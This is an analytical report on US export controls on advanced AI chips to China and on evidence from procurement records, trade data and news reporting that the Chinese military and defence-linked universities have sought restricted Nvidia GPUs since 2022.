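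Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip sold for $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The US licensing policy remains in place.

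Two days later, a new rule tightened access to chips outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The limit is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned users. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

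Congress has been considering tighter limits. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a package of bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes these bills as a small share of the dozens of related measures. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

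### Should the United States sell AI chips to China?

Beijing can limit how much Chinese companies depend on American chips. It decides case by case how many H200s may enter the country, and James reports that Chinese chips already dominate the home market. This weakens the argument by supporters of sales that Chinese companies which build on Nvidia's chips and software will stay dependent on American technology and buy less from Huawei. Selling chips also doesn't guarantee that customers will use American AI models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular open-source family, and that many Western companies run Chinese models on American chips.

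A related worry is that controls push China to build its own industry. Steinfeld (2025) argues that they give Chinese firms and the government a stronger motive to invest, including in directions Washington may not be able to control. Ryan Fedasiuk, lead author of *Silicon Twist*, was sceptical when FedScoop asked him about this in 2022, because China was already spending so heavily that its effort seemed "dialed up to 11". The motive may be real, but Chinese production is still far behind. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, cites an estimate that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. CNAS calculated that the H200 policy could supply roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year. On those figures, sales would help China's AI developers far more in the short run than controls would help its chipmakers.

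The concern about research funding is harder to dismiss, because chip designers pay for new designs out of current sales. Steinfeld argues that controls hinder American companies in research and design, where they are strongest. China was a quarter of the AI chip market when CSET warned about an embargo, but it has since become less important to Nvidia. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its latest quarterly forecast.

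Opponents of sales reply that nobody can separate China's military from its civilian buyers. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) treats any export of advanced AI chips to China as support for the military. That is too sweeping, since many of the chips would run shopping sites and chatbots. There is a much stronger case for the narrower claim that the United States can't verify which chips stay in civilian use. CNAS notes that a buyer can easily redirect chips to another user once they are inside China. Sitonholy illustrates the difficulty, since its customers include both universities and a PLA academy.

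Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that China's military doesn't want the company's chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* disputes this and cites more recent PLA procurement documents.

The effect of these policies depends on how many chips the PLA needs. A laboratory that wants a few dozen GPUs can probably get them under any of the policies, since a handful of chips is easy to resell and hard to trace. Training a large model takes far more chips in one place, with the power and cooling to run them. A limit on total sales is more likely to restrict that kind of work than a certificate about the final user is.

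## Has the Chinese military kept seeking US chips since the 2022 controls?

Yes, researchers have found PLA procurement notices from 2023, 2024 and 2025 that name US-restricted Nvidia chips. In October 2026, a blacklisted university with close military ties named a seller for two H200s. Some requests led to contract awards, but the notices don't prove that the chips were delivered. Much less is known about FPGAs because nearly all of this research is about GPUs.

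### Requests for restricted chips

The largest collection of records comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name a particular chip model, and nearly half of those name the A100 or A800.

That doesn't mean 540 purchases, because one purchase can produce several notices and WireScreen's published totals don't separate requests from awards. The totals also don't separate records from before the controls from later ones, but the models give a rough idea of the dates.

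| Nvidia chip | Rule that first restricted it | Records naming it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022 | 177 |
| H100 | 2022 | 58 |
| A800 | 2023 | 70 |
| H800 | 2023 | 17 |

Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the 2022 rule and began shipping the H100 at about the time the rule came in, so nearly all of the 145 mentions of these three chips must date from after October 2022. One notice can name two chips, so there may be fewer than 145 records. Almost half of the mentions are for the A800, however, and WireScreen dates those to the year or so when the chip could still be sold to China. The A100 has been on sale since 2020, so its 177 records probably include some from before the controls.

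CSET's researchers have found that the Chinese military kept requesting US chips after the 2022 controls. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 of its AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and found some for Nvidia and AMD chips, but they left most semiconductor requests for a later study. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026 and published a few examples. Only some of the chips were restricted.

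One example is a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 so it could use DeepSeek and Qwen language models in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Such modelling can help engineers predict how an aircraft appears to radar or a heat-seeking missile. The DeepSeek model has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Two H100s have enough memory to hold it, so sixteen would be plenty to run the model and probably enough to adapt it to the laboratory's own data.

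The PLA's cyber units have asked for similar numbers. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), a unit in Beijing sought four A100 servers in January 2024 and required them to support hashcat, a password-cracking program. GPUs are well suited to this work because they can test thousands of independent guesses at once. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, thinks the unit most likely wanted to break into accounts. His reading is plausible for a military cyber unit, though security teams also use hashcat to test their own passwords.

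Senior military bodies have also sought US chips. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes two notices from the logistics department of the Central Military Commission. In July 2024 the department announced plans to buy servers with H100s for training large models, and in January 2025 it sought a server with eight H100s and insisted on "genuine licensed products". Burgiss calls the 2025 notice an acquisition, but in both notices the department only announced an intention to buy.

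### From a request to a seller

The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that Sitonholy, the seller in the 2020 Titan V contract, won another military contract in 2022. The contract, worth about $117,000, was to supply data-processing accelerators to a cyber unit in Guangdong province. Public records don't show whether Sitonholy fulfilled it.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring US-origin goods to support the PLA's modernisation. This accusation is stronger evidence than a contract award, which shows only that a company promised to supply goods, but it doesn't show what happened to the Guangdong order. Nvidia told The Wire China that it had done no business with Sitonholy for several years.

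Other chips are harder to find because they are a small part of a larger contract, which a search for chip purchases could easily miss. In late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a telecommunications design institute a $354,000 construction contract that required four Nvidia workstations, among other items. WireScreen also found that military buyers often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, so that the order looked like a purchase of Chinese equipment.

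WireScreen traced 374 companies connected to these deals. Some are large and publicly listed, while others have a single employee and exist only to bid for one blacklisted buyer. Some deserve suspicion because they switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a day, but others are established firms that supply all kinds of computing equipment.

The PLA's wider pool of AI suppliers is similarly mixed. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 contracts with a published price averaged about $256,000, much the same as in 2020. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. But state-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions made up eleven of the top fifteen suppliers. The awards range from drones to translation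 software, so they are evidence of who supplies military AI, not of chip sales.

The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* compared Nvidia's partner directory with WireScreen's procurement records and found that at least 23 of the company's more than 120 Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 from buyers on the Entity List or with military ties. One of the 23, a 13-person firm called Shanghai Pusai, won a 2024 contract to supply a $12,500 workstation to a unit of the Academy of Military Sciences.

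The reporters couldn't establish that every deal included Nvidia products, and another partner, Shandong Yiran, said its sales to military buyers included none. Companies in China can legally sell some of Nvidia's less advanced products to blacklisted universities if the products were made outside the United States. Nvidia says companies in its partner network don't necessarily receive products from it.

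The controls have made US chips harder to buy. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which the United States blacklisted in 2019 for developing military supercomputers, failed to complete some purchases after 2022 and had to advertise them again in a different form. Costello told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and using new kinds of suppliers.

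The PLA has also begun renting chips. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a contract worth about $2.8 million for time on GPUs. The chips stay in a Chinese data centre and the military sends its work to them, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. McFaul and Bresnick found a similar request from July 2024, when a PLA unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 GPUs.

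### University purchases

Chinese universities, some of which do military research, also buy restricted chips. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counted at least 56 restricted US-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million, bought by universities and research institutions. Many were part of large orders for other equipment, often from regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

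It is unclear how many of these buyers have military ties. In September C4ADS (2026) wrote that most had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, but gave no number. This doesn't help much in estimating how many have military ties, because almost every large Chinese university has ties to the government.

Of the four institutions in the July brief, Peking University has indirect links to the defence industry, and Shanghai Maritime University has supplied an institute owned by the state shipbuilder CSSC. Shanghai Maritime's tender was for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help operate a container terminal remotely, and hadn't yet led to an award. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, awarded a contract for four A100s. C4ADS was worried about Minzu University's facial recognition server because of China's surveillance of ethnic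 minorities, and didn't describe a military link.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has much clearer military ties. It does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and The Wire China reports that 26% of its employed graduates worked for Chinese defence contractors in 2019. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2001. The case-by-case licensing of H200s that began in January 2026 doesn't apply to the university.

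On 21 October 2026 the university posted a procurement result for two H200s. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the chips were for its management school, that the seller was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, and that the price for both was 874,700 yuan, or about $61,500 a chip. Reuters, which published the story, couldn't find contact details for the seller. *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the notice doesn't confirm delivery or where the chips came from.

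Baptista's headline is probably right that the university bought the chips. Chinese law requires procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, and two cards are easy to find and carry. Smugglers could have brought them in, or another Chinese customer could have resold them from a licensed shipment. By mid-July a small number of H200 sales to China had gone through, according to congressional testimony by Jeffrey Kessler reported in The Wire China. A management school may well want H200s for ordinary research, so the order isn't good evidence of weapons work.

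In January the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month rental contracts, each for a server with eight H200s, to fine-tune and train AI models. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, half as much as buying two H200s. In April another of the university's institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing services with at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Engineers use such simulations to design aircraft and missiles, but also bridges and wind turbines.

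Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities and research institutions buying or renting restricted chips, including several with close defence links. Shenzhen University, for example, bought three H100s in September for 769,800 yuan. Bloomberg reported that at least seven universities working directly with the PLA sought access to H200s.

Procurement records rarely show how the chips enter China. Using trade data, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It didn't connect those shipments to particular university orders.

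### FPGAs and Chinese alternatives

None of the orders described in these later studies is for a Xilinx chip or any other FPGA. This is weak evidence that the PLA stopped buying them, because WireScreen studied GPUs and C4ADS counted AI chips that the United States restricts, a category that excludes most FPGAs. A laboratory could have bought a few hundred Virtex-7s since 2022 without appearing in either study.

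CSET's research is the most likely place to find evidence of FPGA orders. Probasco and colleagues found requests for AMD chips, but they don't say whether the PLA wanted GPUs or FPGAs, which AMD has sold since it bought Xilinx in 2022. They also found requests for systems to identify radio signals, interfere with satellite communications and detect submarines by sonar. FPGAs suit much of this work, so the PLA probably still needs them, whether from Xilinx or a Chinese maker such as Pango.

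The evidence that the PLA has begun to buy Chinese AI chips is stronger. CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in its 2020 records. By April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick had reported that many of the procurement documents in their collection required domestic technology. According to The New York Times, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found that the military had awarded contracts to companies whose use of Huawei's AI chips was a key selling point.

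AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) quotes a finding by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China is trying to evade export controls to get the most advanced chips for its military AI programme. The commission's annual report of 18 November 2026 concluded that Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan chips still trail the more advanced products from Nvidia and AMD. A PLA unit may therefore use Huawei chips where they are good enough and look for Nvidia chips where they aren't, or where its software was written for Nvidia's.

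### Does the PLA rely on Nvidia?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them to build up its forces. In June 2026 company spokesman John Rizzo responded to the WireScreen study by saying that China had more than enough domestic chips for every military use, "with millions to spare". He called it "silly" to think that the PLA relied on a small number of Nvidia chips, since advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 or more. The company repeated the point about domestic chips to The Wire China that summer.

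Huang was Nvidia's chief executive when it made all of these statements. He resigned on 12 November 2026, one day after the Reuters story on Northwestern Polytechnical, and Nvidia named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. Nvidia hadn't responded to a request for comment for that story.

McFaul and Bresnick correctly reply to Huang that PLA units keep asking for the chips. The May 2025 request for sixteen H100s would be unlikely if the military avoided American hardware on principle. However, they acknowledge that their documents can't show how many US chips the PLA uses. The requests show that parts of the PLA want Nvidia chips, but not that the military as a whole depends on them.

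Rizzo's comparison with systems of 100,000 chips is fair if the worry is that the PLA will train its own frontier model. It is much less relevant to the uses in the tenders, because cracking passwords or running a 70-billion-parameter model takes only a handful of GPUs.

Nvidia also told The Wire China that the PLA's supposed reliance amounted to "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". That seems too low, at least for what the military has asked for. Three of the requests described above, for sixteen H100s, an eight-GPU server and four A100 servers, come to about 56 GPUs if each A100 server held eight. The National University of Defense Technology awarded a $55 million contract for a cluster of 474 computing nodes to Digital China, a large distributor. WireScreen's announcement doesn't name the cluster's processors, but if each node held even one Nvidia GPU, the total would be at least 474, many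 times Nvidia's figure.

Costello, by contrast, overstates the evidence. He told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military, but the records document suppliers' agreements to deliver, not deliveries. Some purchases failed, including the Jiangnan Institute's, but it's unlikely that they all did. Units would hardly have kept naming the same chips in their notices for three years if nobody could supply them.

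The PLA also benefits from US chips it doesn't buy. McFaul and Bresnick found requests to use DeepSeek's models for translation, cyber operations and control of unmanned vehicles, and DeepSeek trained its models on US-designed chips. More than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China. A PLA unit can run models like these on Huawei chips without ordering anything from Nvidia.
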